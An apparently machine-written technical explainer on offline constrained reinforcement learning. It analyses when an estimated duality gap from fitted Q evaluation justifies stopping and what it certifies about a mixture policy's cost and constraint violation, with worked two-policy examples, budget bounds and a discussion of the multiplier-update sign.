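# The Estimated Duality Gap from Fitted Q Evaluation as a Stopping Rule and Safety Certificate in Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning

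## Learning a constrained policy from a fixed dataset

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, a learner looks for a policy with low long-run cost. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. In offline (or batch) reinforcement learning, the learner has only a fixed dataset of past decisions and their outcomes, and cannot try new actions. In the constrained version, the policy must also keep other costs, such as injuries or wear on a machine, within limits. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, proposed an algorithm that treats this problem as a game between a policy and a set of penalties. The algorithm stops when the estimated duality gap is small enough and returns the policy it has reached. It is harder to determine how much a small gap guarantees about the policy's cost and safety,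 because the algorithm computes the gap from the same limited data.

The case for learning offline is strongest when the system includes people. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) mentions clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education. Accurate simulators of patients or students are hard to build, and a learner that experiments on real ones will make its worst mistakes early. Learning from logs of normal operation avoids that risk.

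### Policies, costs and limits

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state x, the policy π picks an action a, the system incurs a cost c(x, a), and it moves to a new state x′ with probability p(x′ | x, a). The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" refers to. A distribution χ supplies the starting state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later costs, so the expected discounted main cost of a policy is

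C(π) = E[ c(x₀, a₀) + γ c(x₁, a₁) + γ² c(x₂, a₂) + … ].

Rewards enter as negative costs, and lower is always better. A constrained process has further cost functions g₁, …, g_m. Their expected discounted totals form a vector G(π), and a vector τ holds the limits. The problem is then to

minimise C(π) subject to G(π) ≤ τ.

In one experiment by Le and colleagues, for example, a policy drives a simulated racing car, with raw pixels as the state and twelve combinations of steering, gas and brake as the actions. Covering new track lowers the main cost and every time step raises it slightly, so a low main cost means fast driving. The first constraint cost is 1 whenever the car brakes and 0 otherwise, and the second is the car's distance from the centre of the lane. Each limit is 75% of the level reached by a policy trained without constraints. Both constraints conflict with speed, because a fast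 policy brakes often and cuts corners.

These limits apply to the expected cost. With γ = 0.99, a car that braked at every step would have a braking cost of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A limit of 10 therefore admits a policy that brakes about a tenth of the time on every drive, but also one that never brakes on nine drives out of ten and brakes constantly on the tenth. The expectation is easier to interpret when the cost marks a single disastrous event. In a second experiment, on a grid with holes in it, the constraint cost is 1 for stepping into a hole, which ends the episode. Ignoring discounting, the limit of 0.1 is then the highest acceptable probability of failure.

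### The dataset and off-policy evaluation

Each record in the dataset, called a transition, contains a state, the action taken there, the next state, and the costs. The behaviour policy, π_D, is the policy or mix of policies that produced these records, and it may have broken every limit. The racing car dataset had about 94,000 transitions from roughly 1,500 drives. A designer can add a safety cost after the data is collected if it can be computed from the recorded states and actions.

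The dataset contains no drives by the new policy π, and an offline learner may not run π to collect them. It has to estimate C(π) and G(π) from data that another policy generated, a task known as off-policy evaluation. Testing a classifier is easier, because one can count its mistakes on stored examples that stay the same whichever classifier one tests. As Jiang and Xie point out, the error rate of a fixed classifier is a plain average over the data, so a standard inequality places the estimate within √(ln(2/δ)/2n) of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, that is about 1.4 percentage points. A driving policy, however, changes where the car goes. If it brakes later in one corner, the car enters the next at a speed that may appear nowhere in the records. The average braking cost in the dataset therefore describes π_D, not π.

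The most direct method, importance sampling, weights each recorded trajectory by the ratio of its probability under π to its probability under π_D. This gives an unbiased estimate as long as π_D sometimes takes every action that π takes. However, the weight is a product over all the steps, so it can grow exponentially with their number. Jiang and Xie give an example with one state and two actions, where π_D chooses each action with equal probability. If π always picks the first action, only about one in a million recorded trajectories of 20 steps will match it at every step, and importance sampling gives all the others zero weight. Yet the problem is trivial, since about half the recorded steps show the first action's cost directly. Importance sampling does not use this information because it does not take into account that all the trajectories pass through the same state.

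Off-policy evaluation also has a use outside training. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes it as a "natural deployment gate", a check on a finished policy before anyone runs it. The survey notes that evaluating one policy requires data only along the path that this policy would follow. The constrained learner relies on evaluation much more heavily, because it has to evaluate a new policy in every round and uses the results to guide its search.

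### Q-functions and Bellman operators

Methods that use the states work with Q-functions. For a policy π and a given cost, Qᵖ(x, a) is the expected discounted cost of taking action a in state x and then following π. Averaging Qᵖ(x, π(x)) over the starting states gives C(π), and averaging each constraint cost's own Q-function in the same way gives the matching entry of G(π).

A Q-function has to agree with itself from one step to the next: the cost from here on equals the cost now plus the discounted cost from the next state on. The Bellman evaluation operator, Tᵖ, expresses this. It turns any function f of states and actions into another:

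(Tᵖf)(x, a) = c(x, a) + γ E[ f(x′, π(x′)) ].

Qᵖ is the only function that the operator leaves unchanged. Applying the operator repeatedly to any starting function converges to Qᵖ, and each application multiplies the largest error by at most γ. For example, if a policy brakes at every step and γ = 0.9, the estimate of its braking cost starts at zero, becomes 1, 1.9 and then 2.71, and approaches the true value of 10.

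The Bellman optimality operator, T, replaces the policy's next action by the cheapest one:

(Tf)(x, a) = c(x, a) + γ E[ min over a′ of f(x′, a′) ].

The fixed point of T is the Q-function of an optimal policy, which chooses the action with the lowest value in each state. We can therefore use Tᵖ to evaluate a policy and T to find a good one. Both operators contain an expectation over the next state, whose distribution the learner does not know. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) approximates Tᵖ, and fitted Q iteration (FQI) approximates T, by repeated regression on the recorded transitions.

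### Mixture policies

Suppose only two driving policies are available. The fast one has a main cost of 10 and a braking cost of 8, and the slow one has a main cost of 20 and a braking cost of 2. The limit on braking cost is 5, so the fast policy exceeds it, while the slow policy stays well under it but has twice the main cost. A mixture policy draws one of several stored policies at the start of an episode and follows it throughout. An even mixture of the fast and slow policies has a main cost of 15 and a braking cost of exactly 5.

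If a mixture draws policy πᵢ with probability αᵢ, its expected cost is the weighted average C(mixture) = Σ αᵢ C(πᵢ), and the same holds for G. The objective and the constraints are therefore linear in the weights αᵢ, however complicated the individual policies are. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, shows that without randomness the loss can be as large as the whole difference in value between the best and the worst policy, and that even deciding whether some deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, which means no efficient general method is known.

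The same post gives the argument against mixtures, which is that when a random draw decides what a customer sees or how a car drives, the decision is hard to explain or to hold anyone accountable for. Mixtures also pose a safety problem because they respect the limit only on average over the draw. In the example, half the drives use a policy whose braking cost is 8. Someone who deploys a single policy from the mixture therefore cannot assume that it meets the limit.

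### The Lagrangian and the game

The Lagrangian folds the constraints into the objective by putting a price on them:

L(π, λ) = C(π) + λ · (G(π) − τ).

Each constraint has a nonnegative multiplier in λ, which sets how much L increases per unit of that constraint's cost. If the multipliers are unbounded, maximising L over λ gives C(π) for a policy that satisfies the constraints and infinity for any other. Minimising this maximum over policies is therefore equivalent to solving the constrained problem. Practical algorithms cap the sum of the multipliers at a budget B, which makes the penalty for a violation large but finite.

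In the driving example, the fast policy has L = 10 + 3λ and the slow one has L = 20 − 3λ. A best response to λ is a policy that minimises L for that λ. The fast policy is the best response when λ is below 5/3, and the slow one is when λ is above 5/3. At λ = 5/3, both policies and every mixture of them have L = 15, so all are best responses, but only the even mixture solves the constrained problem. Training once against the right λ is therefore not enough. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays the three moves at random, every strategy does equally well, but only random play is safe if the opponent can change strategy.

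This suggests treating the problem as a game in which one player chooses policies to minimize L and the other chooses multipliers to maximize it. Since L is linear in the multipliers and in the mixture weights, the order of play does not affect the value of the game, provided that Slater's condition holds, which requires some policy to satisfy every constraint strictly. In the example, the value is 15 in either order.

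The players reach the solution over repeated rounds. In each round, the policy player finds a best response to the current multipliers. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the single cost c + λ · g, because the term λ · τ is the same for every policy. A single policy is always enough for a best response, because a linear function of the mixture weights reaches its minimum at one of the pure policies. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) explains this for a similar game. The multiplier player then raises the multipliers on constraints that the policy violates and lowers them on constraints with slack. It follows a no-regret rule, so over many rounds its average payoff becomes at least as good as that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The solution is the uniform mixture of all the policies so far, paired with the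 average of the multipliers. In the driving example, the multiplier would hover around 5/3 while the policy player alternated between fast and slow policies, and the mixture would approach half of each.

The rounds could go on indefinitely, so the algorithm needs a stopping rule. A natural measure is how much the players could still gain by departing from their average play. The duality gap is the sum of these possible gains. It equals the highest value of L over multipliers for the current mixture, minus the lowest value of L over policies for the current average multipliers. Le and colleagues stop when their estimate of the gap is at or below a threshold ω. The question is when such an estimate justifies stopping, and what it then implies about the mixture's cost relative to that of the best policy within the limits, and about its constraint costs relative to τ. In the work of Miryoosefi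 and colleagues, the learner can run each policy and average the costs it observes, but offline, both terms of the gap have to be estimated by off-policy evaluation.

### Where the method came from

Le and colleagues were inspired by work on fair classification. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for finding the most accurate classifier that meets a fairness condition, such as approving the same share of applicants in every group. The method uses the same kind of game, with classifiers in place of policies and a cap on the multipliers. It stops once neither player could gain more than a chosen amount ν, and its answer is a random draw among classifiers.

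The stopping test is well justified in that setting because error rates and approval rates on the training data can be counted exactly. If the classification subroutine finds the best response, the computed gap is the true gap for the training data. The remaining error is the difference between the sample and the population, which Agarwal and colleagues bound by a term that, for most families of classifiers, shrinks like one over the square root of the number of examples.

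Le and colleagues note that with sequential decisions, one can no longer verify the constraints by passing the training data through the learned rule, so they use FQE instead. In the abstract of their technical report, they introduce FQE as a way "to certify constraint satisfaction". In the abstract of the conference version, they present it more modestly as part of off-policy learning.

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count the 2019 method among the first of its kind but argue that evaluation errors can build up over the rounds. Their practical algorithm chooses among a few fixed multiplier values without off-policy evaluation. It runs for a set number of iterations and returns the last policy, so it has no duality gap to test. Lagrangian methods remain in use. *CORMA* (2026) includes versions with one multiplier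 per constraint among its baselines, and *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) applies the dual problem to learning from human preferences, where a formula gives the best policy for any multipliers, so only the multipliers must be found.

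## What a small duality gap proves when all values are exact

Suppose the learner has exact values of C(π) and G(π) for every policy and always finds a true best response. The only remaining error comes from stopping the game before it reaches equilibrium. A small duality gap then limits how far the mixture's cost can lie above the best achievable cost, with almost no further assumptions. It can also limit how far the mixture exceeds its constraints, but only if the multiplier budget B is large enough.

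### The gap for one policy and one set of multipliers

Let π be a mixture policy and λ̂ the average of the multipliers over the rounds so far. The upper value U(π) is the highest Lagrangian value that the multiplier player could reach against π within its budget:

U(π) = max over λ of [ C(π) + λ · (G(π) − τ) ], where every λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λ_m ≤ B.

The expression in brackets is linear in λ, so the player does best by putting its money in one place. If π exceeds some limits, the whole budget goes on the constraint with the largest excess. If π respects them all, a positive multiplier can only lower the value or leave it unchanged, and the player may as well spend nothing. Let v(π) be the largest amount by which any Gᵢ(π) exceeds τᵢ, or zero if none does. Then

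U(π) = C(π) + B · v(π).

Le and colleagues get the same formula by adding a slack coordinate to the multipliers, for a dummy constraint whose excess is always zero. Their update rule keeps the sum of the multipliers at exactly B, so the slack coordinate holds the part of B left over from the real constraints. If B is 3 and the only real multiplier is 0.9, the slack coordinate is 2.1 and adds nothing to the Lagrangian.

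The formula uses only the largest excess, and it compares the excesses without rescaling them. In the racing experiment, it would compare a discounted count of braking steps with a discounted distance from the centre of the lane, so the designer's choice of units affects which constraint dominates U.

The lower value is the lowest Lagrangian value that any policy could reach against λ̂:

D(λ̂) = min over π′ of [ C(π′) + λ̂ · (G(π′) − τ) ].

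Textbooks call D the dual function. In this notation, the duality gap of the pair (π, λ̂) is

Γ = U(π) − D(λ̂).

The duality gap, U(π) − D(λ̂), cannot be negative, because the Lagrangian value L(π, λ̂) is at most U(π), the maximum over multipliers, and at least D(λ̂), the minimum over policies. The distance from L(π, λ̂) up to U(π) is the most the multiplier player could gain by changing λ̂ alone, and the distance down to D(λ̂) is the most the policy player could gain by changing π alone.

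### An example with two policies

For example, a problem might have two policies and one constraint with a limit of 0.4. Policy A has a main cost of 0 and a constraint cost of 1. Policy B has a main cost of 1 and a constraint cost of 0. A mixture that puts weight w on policy A has main cost C = 1 − w and constraint cost G = w, so the best mixture within the limit has w = 0.4 and a main cost of 0.6.

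Policy A has a Lagrangian value of 0.6λ at multiplier λ, and policy B has a value of 1 − 0.4λ. The lower value D(λ) is the smaller of the two. It rises with λ while policy A is the best response, peaks at 0.6 when λ = 1, and then falls.

Suppose the budget is 3 and the game has reached an even mixture, w = 0.5, with an average multiplier of 0.9. The mixture has a cost of 0.5 and exceeds the limit by 0.1, so its upper value is 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.8. The lower value is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, from policy A, so the gap is 0.26. L(π, λ̂) is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.59, so the multiplier player could gain 0.8 − 0.59 = 0.21 and the policy player could gain 0.59 − 0.54 = 0.05.

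### The bound on cost

Let C* be the lowest main cost of any mixture that satisfies all the limits, and π* a mixture that attains it. The multipliers are nonnegative and π* exceeds no limit, so the penalty term λ̂ · (G(π*) − τ) is zero or negative, and L(π*, λ̂) ≤ C*. The lower value is a minimum over all policies, π* among them. It follows that D(λ̂) ≤ C*, a fact known as weak duality. TTIC's *Lagrange Multipliers and KKT* (2026), a set of lecture notes, calls it "the basic certificate statement for constrained convex optimization". The bound on cost follows in one line:

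C(π) ≤ C(π) + B · v(π) = U(π) = D(λ̂) + Γ ≤ C* + Γ.

A gap of 0.26 therefore proves that the mixture's cost is at most 0.26 above that of the best mixture within the limits. The proof does not require knowing C* or having a near-optimal λ̂. It does not require Slater's condition either, because weak duality holds for every constrained problem, convex or not, as Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel note in their *Convex Optimization* lecture slides. The proof does require D(λ̂) to be a true minimum over every policy in the class that defines C*. A policy outside that class could have a cost below C*.

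The argument also works for any policy, whether or not the game produced it, which is useful to someone who wants to deploy a single policy instead of a mixture. Policy B on its own has an upper value of 1 and, against the same multiplier of 0.9, a gap of 0.46. This proves that its cost is at most 0.46 too high, and the true excess is 0.4. Policy A on its own has a gap of 1.26. The mixture's gap of 0.26 does not apply to either policy alone.

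### The bound on constraint violation

Rearranging the same line gives

B · v(π) ≤ C* − C(π) + Γ.

If the mixture cost at least C*, its violation would be at most Γ/B. But a policy that breaks the limits can cost less than C*, because C* is the lowest cost only among policies that respect them. In the example, C* is 0.6, but the even mixture costs 0.5 because it uses policy A more than the limit allows. A bound on violation therefore has to include a bound on how far below C* a policy's cost can fall by breaking the limits.

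Le and colleagues use a crude bound on the saving: it cannot exceed the range of possible costs. Their lemma then bounds the violation by 2(C̄ + ω)/B, where C̄ is the largest possible main cost and ω is the stopping threshold. In the example, with C̄ = 1 and ω = 0.26, the bound is 0.84, although no policy can exceed the limit by more than 0.6. The bound also never falls below 2C̄/B, however small the gap becomes.

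Strong duality gives a much better bound. It is the statement that the best lower value equals the best achievable cost, so that some multipliers λ* satisfy D(λ*) = C*. Slater's condition guarantees that such multipliers exist. Write ‖λ*‖ for their sum. Since D(λ*) is a minimum over policies, it is no higher than the value for π:

C* = D(λ*) ≤ C(π) + λ* · (G(π) − τ) ≤ C(π) + ‖λ*‖ · v(π).

A policy's cost can thus fall below the optimal cost by at most ‖λ*‖ for each unit by which the policy exceeds the limits. Boyd and colleagues derive the same inequality as a sensitivity result, which bounds how much loosening the constraints can lower the optimal cost. *First-order methods for stochastic and finite-sum convex optimization with deterministic constraints* (2025) has a version for general convex problems. In the example, λ* is 1, and the mixture exceeds the limit by 0.1 and has a cost exactly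 0.1 below the optimum.

Putting this into the earlier inequality gives (B − ‖λ*‖) · v(π) ≤ Γ, and so

v(π) ≤ Γ / (B − ‖λ*‖), provided that B is larger than ‖λ*‖.

For the even mixture, the bound is 0.26/(3 − 1) = 0.13, while the true violation is 0.1. The bound is loose because the multiplier was 0.9 instead of 1. With λ̂ = 1, the lower value would be 0.6, the gap 0.2 and the bound exactly 0.1.

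This conversion is standard in optimisation. Beck's 2017 textbook states it as a theorem, which *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) restates for constrained policies. If the penalty B is at least 2‖λ*‖, twice the size of the optimal multipliers, the bound above is at most 2Γ/B. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025) prove a similar result in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*. They cap each multiplier separately, at a level above the largest entry of λ*, and then compare λ* with a copy in which one entry is raised to the cap. The other terms cancel, which leaves a bound on the corresponding constraint.

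The following pairs all come from the two-policy example with a budget of 3.

| Weight on policy A | Multiplier | Upper value | Lower value | Gap | Violation | Bound on violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.80 | 0 | 1.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

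The third row has the optimal mixture but a gap of 0.6, because a multiplier of zero gives a useless lower value. A large gap is therefore no evidence that the policy is bad, since bad multipliers alone can cause it.

### How large the budget must be

The condition on B matters a great deal. With B = 0.5 in the example, exceeding the limit by one unit adds at most 0.5 in penalties and lowers the main cost by 1. The game then settles on policy A alone with a multiplier of 0.5. The upper value is 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, the lower value is also 0.3, and the gap is zero. Yet policy A exceeds the limit by 0.6, the most that any policy can. The bound on the main cost is still correct, since policy A's main cost is below C*, but it does not show that the policy satisfies the constraint.

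To choose B safely, one needs an upper bound on ‖λ*‖, and Slater's condition supplies it. Suppose that some policy π₀ stays below every limit by a margin of at least s. Its Lagrangian value at λ* is then at most C(π₀) − s‖λ*‖, and it is at least D(λ*), which equals C*. Rearranged,

‖λ*‖ ≤ (C(π₀) − C*) / s.

*Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) contains this derivation for one constraint, and *Primal subgradient methods with predefined stepsizes* (2023) contains the version for several. In the example, policy B has cost 1 and margin 0.4, which gives (1 − 0.6)/0.4 = 1, the exact value of λ*. In practice C* is unknown, but it can be replaced by any lower bound, such as the value D(0.9) = 0.54 from the game. This gives ‖λ*‖ ≤ 1.15, and the violation bound becomes 0.26/1.85, about 0.14. The learner has access to every quantity in this calculation.

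The certificate is therefore weak unless some policy has a wide margin and a modest cost. Le and colleagues assume Slater's condition and remark that, if it fails, one can raise the limits by a tiny amount. This restores the condition, but the margin it creates is just as tiny. If main costs range from 0 to 1 and the limits go up by 0.001, the bound on ‖λ*‖ is 1,000, and a budget chosen from it must be larger than 1,000. Buckley and colleagues loosen the limits this way when they are willing to accept small violations, so their multiplier cap is inversely proportional to the violation they allow.

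Under Slater's condition, any finite budget B above ‖λ*‖ is enough to solve the constrained problem exactly, because a gap of zero then forces the violation to zero and the cost to C*. Le and colleagues also write that an exact solution requires an infinite budget, which can be true without the condition. One of TTIC's examples is to minimise x subject to x² ≤ 0, which only x = 0 satisfies. A violation of 0.0001 allows x = −0.01, which lowers the objective by 100 per unit of violation, and a violation of 0.000001 lowers it by 1,000 per unit. This ratio grows without limit as the violation shrinks, so no finite multiplier can enforce the constraint exactly. For every budget B, the point x = −1/(2B) has a gap of zero when paired with the multiplier B, but it still violates the constraint by 1/(4B²).

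This problem cannot arise when the learner mixes a finite number of policies. Finding the best weights is then a linear program, so strong duality holds and finite optimal multipliers exist whenever some mixture satisfies the constraints, even if none satisfies them strictly. In this case, Slater's condition adds a way to bound the size of the multipliers.

Setting B very high tightens the bound on violation but loosens the bound on cost. For the even mixture, a budget of 30 would tighten the violation bound to 0.102. But the same violation would then add 3 to the upper value, raising the gap to 2.96 and leaving the cost bound too loose to be useful until the game has run for much longer. Common choices of B are more moderate. *Accuracy Certificates for Convex Minimization with Inexact Oracle* (2023) adds 1 to a known bound on the size of the optimal multipliers, and Buckley and colleagues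 set B to twice their bound.

### Choosing a threshold in advance

When all values are exact, the learner can check a finished policy by comparing G(π) with τ, so it does not need the bound on the violation for that purpose. The bound is useful earlier, for choosing the threshold ω. Any mixture that the algorithm returns will have a violation of at most ω/(B − ‖λ*‖), so a designer who can tolerate a violation of 0.01 in the example, with a budget of 3, should set ω to 0.02. The same ω also guarantees that the cost is at most 0.02 above C*.

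Optimisation researchers used such bounds for this purpose well before researchers in constrained reinforcement learning did. *Approximate Primal Solutions and Rate Analysis in Dual Subgradient Methods* (2007) bounds the violation and cost of averaged solutions at every iteration, under Slater's condition, and presents these bounds as "practical stopping criteria". *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (2020) applies the conversion to a learner that explores while it learns. It first bounds the reward shortfall plus a multiple of the violation for the average of the policies used, then derives a bound on the violation alone.

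If the gap is positive, the bound still allows some violation. When no violation is acceptable, the designer can give the algorithm a stricter limit. With a limit of 0.39 instead of 0.4, a policy can exceed the stricter limit by up to 0.01 and still meet the original one, while the optimal cost rises only from 0.60 to 0.61. Buckley and colleagues also tighten the limit in the setting where they allow no violation. The tightened problem must still have a solution, so here too the available margin determines how strict the new limit can be.

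### Problems with "zero duality gap" and values that stop changing

The phrase "duality gap" has a second use that is easy to confuse with Γ. Buckley and colleagues write that their formulation of the constrained problem "exhibits zero duality gap", a result they credit to Paternain and co-authors (2019). This means strong duality, a property of the problem in which the lowest upper value over all policies equals the highest lower value over all multipliers. In the two-policy example both values are 0.6 regardless of what any algorithm does, but a learner that starts with policy A and a multiplier of zero has a pair with a gap of 1.8.

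The two notions are related because the gap of a pair that respects the limits can shrink to zero only if strong duality holds. Without it, even an optimal solution may be impossible to certify. TTIC's notes give the example of minimising e^(−x), with y positive, subject to x²/y ≤ 0. Only x = 0 satisfies the constraint, so the best permitted cost is 1. For any multiplier, a large x makes the cost negligible and a far larger y makes the penalty negligible, so the lower value is always 0. The optimal solution therefore has a gap of 1 whichever multiplier is chosen.

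A small change from one round to the next also cannot replace the gap, because it proves nothing about cost or violation. In a uniform mixture of t policies, the newest policy has a weight of only 1/t. After 1,000 rounds, one more round can therefore move the mixture's cost by at most a thousandth of the range of possible costs, whether or not the mixture is good.

The two-policy example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose the multiplier starts at zero and each round raises it by 0.001 times the latest policy's violation. Policy A is the best response as long as the multiplier is below 1, and it exceeds the limit by 0.6, so the multiplier rises by 0.0006 per round. After 1,000 rounds, the multiplier is about 0.6 and has averaged 0.3. The mixture still consists of policy A alone, so its cost and constraint cost have not changed since the first round. With a budget of 3, the gap is 1.62.

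## How the algorithm estimates the gap and decides to stop

An offline learner has neither exact values nor true best responses, so Le and colleagues use fitted Q iteration (FQI) to search for the best response and fitted Q evaluation (FQE) to estimate every cost. They then compute the gap as if the FQI response and the FQE estimates were exact.

### Two sequences of regressions

FQI and FQE both start from an arbitrary function Q₀ of states and actions and replace it K times. In step k, the learner attaches a target yᵢ to each recorded state and action (xᵢ, aᵢ) and fits a new function to the targets by least squares:

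Qₖ = the function f in F that minimises (1/n) Σ ( f(xᵢ, aᵢ) − yᵢ )².

F is the function class, for example all neural networks of a certain shape. In FQE, which estimates the cost of a given policy π, the target is

yᵢ = cᵢ + γ Qₖ₋₁(x′ᵢ, π(x′ᵢ)).

In FQI, which looks for a policy with a low cost, the target is

yᵢ = cᵢ + γ min over a of Qₖ₋₁(x′ᵢ, a).

The FQE and FQI targets differ only in the action used at the next state. FQE uses the action π would choose, while FQI uses the one with the lowest current estimated cost. Suppose a record has a cost of 1, γ is 0.9, and Qₖ₋₁ assigns a value of 3 to braking in the next state and 5 to accelerating. The FQI target is then 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. If π accelerates in that state, the FQE target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5.

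After the last regression, FQI returns the policy that picks the action with the lowest Q_K in each state. FQE returns the values Q_K(x, π(x)), and their average over the starting states is the estimate Ĉ(π). Running FQE with a constraint cost in place of c gives an entry of Ĝ(π).

The regression is needed to average over possible next states, because each target uses only the one that was recorded. Suppose two records have the same state, action and cost of 1, but their next states have values of 4 and 8. The targets are 4.6 and 8.2. The least-squares prediction for that state-action pair is their mean, 6.4, which equals 1 + 0.9 × 6, the cost plus the discounted average value of the next state. With enough data and a rich enough function class, each regression therefore comes close to one application of the Bellman operator, Tᵖ for FQE and T for FQI.

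Unlike importance sampling, FQE does not need the probabilities with which the behaviour policy chose its actions. It only needs the action that π would take in each recorded next state, which the learner can always compute. If the dataset has no record of that action in that state, the estimated value is an extrapolation.

The estimate also depends on the number of regressions, K. If Q₀ is zero and every regression is perfect, Q_K includes only the costs of the first K steps. For the car that brakes at every step, whose true cost is 100 when γ = 0.99, FQE would return 63.4 after 100 regressions and 99.3 after 500.

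FQI was already an established method in 2019. Le and colleagues list earlier uses in spoken dialogue systems, robot soccer and clinical treatment.

### One round of the algorithm

The algorithm first divides the budget B equally among the m constraints and the slack coordinate, so each starts with B/(m + 1). Each round t then has seven steps.

1. Run FQI with the single cost c + λₜ · g. The result, πₜ, is the approximate best response to the current multipliers.
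2. Run FQE on πₜ once for the main cost and once for each constraint cost, to obtain Ĉ(πₜ) and Ĝ(πₜ).
3. Average these estimates over all rounds so far to get Ĉ(π̂ₜ) and Ĝ(π̂ₜ) for the uniform mixture π̂ₜ, and average the multipliers to get λ̂ₜ.
4. Run FQI again, this time with the cost c + λ̂ₜ · g, and evaluate the resulting policy π̃ with another m + 1 runs of FQE.
5. Compute the upper estimate Û = Ĉ(π̂ₜ) + B · v̂, where v̂ is the estimate of the mixture's largest excess, v(π̂ₜ). Compute the lower estimate D̂ = Ĉ(π̃) + λ̂ₜ · (Ĝ(π̃) − τ).
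6. If Û − D̂ ≤ ω, stop and return the mixture π̂ₜ.
7. Otherwise, update the multipliers from the estimated excess of πₜ and begin the next round.

The algorithm runs FQI a second time because πₜ is a response to the latest multipliers, while the gap involves their average. In the driving example with a fast and a slow policy, the latest multiplier might be 1.8 and the average 1.6. The slow policy is the best response to the latest multiplier, while the fast policy is the best response to the average. FQI also estimates the lowest Lagrangian value, in the function Q_K, but the algorithm does not use this estimate. It evaluates π̃ with FQE, like every other policy.

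The algorithm runs FQE separately on c and on each of the m constraint costs in g, because the upper estimate requires the Lagrangian at the worst multipliers for the mixture and the update requires the excess on each constraint. A single run on the combined cost c + λₜ · g would take less computation than these m + 1 runs, but it would give the Lagrangian only at λₜ.

The averaging in step 3 requires no new regressions and adds no error to the stored estimates, because the expected costs of a mixture are the averages of its members' costs. This holds only if the learner returns the actual mixture. In an appendix, Le and colleagues give a variant that represents each policy by a vector of weights. The variant averages the policies' estimated costs in the same way but returns the single policy defined by the average weight vector. That policy can behave differently from every member of the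 mixture, so the estimated gap does not apply to it.

Choosing one of the stored πₜ by its FQE estimates is a safer way to get a single policy, which Le and colleagues also suggest. Estimating that policy's gap takes no further regressions, because the upper estimate comes from the stored values and the lower estimate from step 5 stays the same.

Each round takes two runs of FQI and 2(m + 1) runs of FQE. The racing car has two constraints, so each round takes eight runs in total. If each run had 100 regressions, one round would take 800 regressions on about 94,000 transitions. Step 4 takes half of this work and is needed only for the stopping test, since π̃ neither joins the mixture nor affects the multipliers. A designer could run the test only every tenth round, which would save about 45% of the work per round and add at most nine rounds at the end.

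### The multiplier update and its sign

Let zₜ be the vector of estimated excesses Ĝ(πₜ) − τ, with a zero added for the slack coordinate. The update, known as exponentiated gradient, multiplies each entry of λ by an exponential factor and then rescales all the entries so that they again sum to B:

λₜ₊₁[i] = B · λₜ[i] exp(η zₜ[i]) / Σⱼ λₜ[j] exp(η zₜ[j]).

The learning rate η sets the step size. A constraint that πₜ violates has a positive z, so its share of the budget grows relative to that of the slack coordinate, and it shrinks if πₜ satisfies the constraint with a margin. Without the slack coordinate, the multiplier in a problem with one constraint would equal B in every round, because the rescaling would undo any change.

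The formula above has a plus sign in the exponent, but Le and colleagues print exp(−ηz) in their technical report. The minus sign also appears in the conference version and in two doctoral theses that reprint the algorithm, Le's *New Frameworks for Structured Policy Learning* (2020) and Voloshin's *Guaranteed Policy Performance in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). With the minus sign, the update lowers the multiplier on a violated constraint, but a player who maximises the Lagrangian should raise it.

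For example, with one constraint and a budget of 3, the initial multipliers are 1.5 for the constraint and 1.5 for the slack coordinate. Suppose the first policy exceeds the limit by 0.6, so that z = (0.6, 0), and η is 0.5. With a plus sign in the exponent, the update multiplies the first entry by e^0.3, about 1.35, and the constraint's multiplier is 1.72 after rescaling, compared with 1.28 with a minus sign.

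Over many rounds, the two signs lead to very different results. The table shows this for the two-policy example from the previous section. Policy A does better on the objective but exceeds the limit by 0.6, while policy B does worse but stays 0.4 below the limit. The budget is 3, η is 0.5, and all values and best responses are exact.

| Rounds | Gap with plus sign | Gap with minus sign |
|---|---|---|
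| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0.155 | 0.837 |
| 50 | 0.052 | 1.111 |
| 100 | 0.039 | 1.155 |

At the initial multiplier of 1.5, policy B is the best response. With the plus sign, policy B's slack lowers the multiplier until policy A becomes the best response in the fifth round. From then on, the multiplier moves between 0.93 and 1.20, and policy A is the best response in two out of five rounds, which equals its weight in the optimal mixture. With the minus sign, the slack raises the multiplier towards 3, policy B remains the best response in every round, and the gap grows towards 1.2.

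The wrong sign prevents the algorithm from converging, but the test is still valid. With exact values, the bounds of the previous section hold for any mixture and any multipliers within the budget, whatever rule produced them. In this example, the algorithm would never stop if the threshold were below 0.6.

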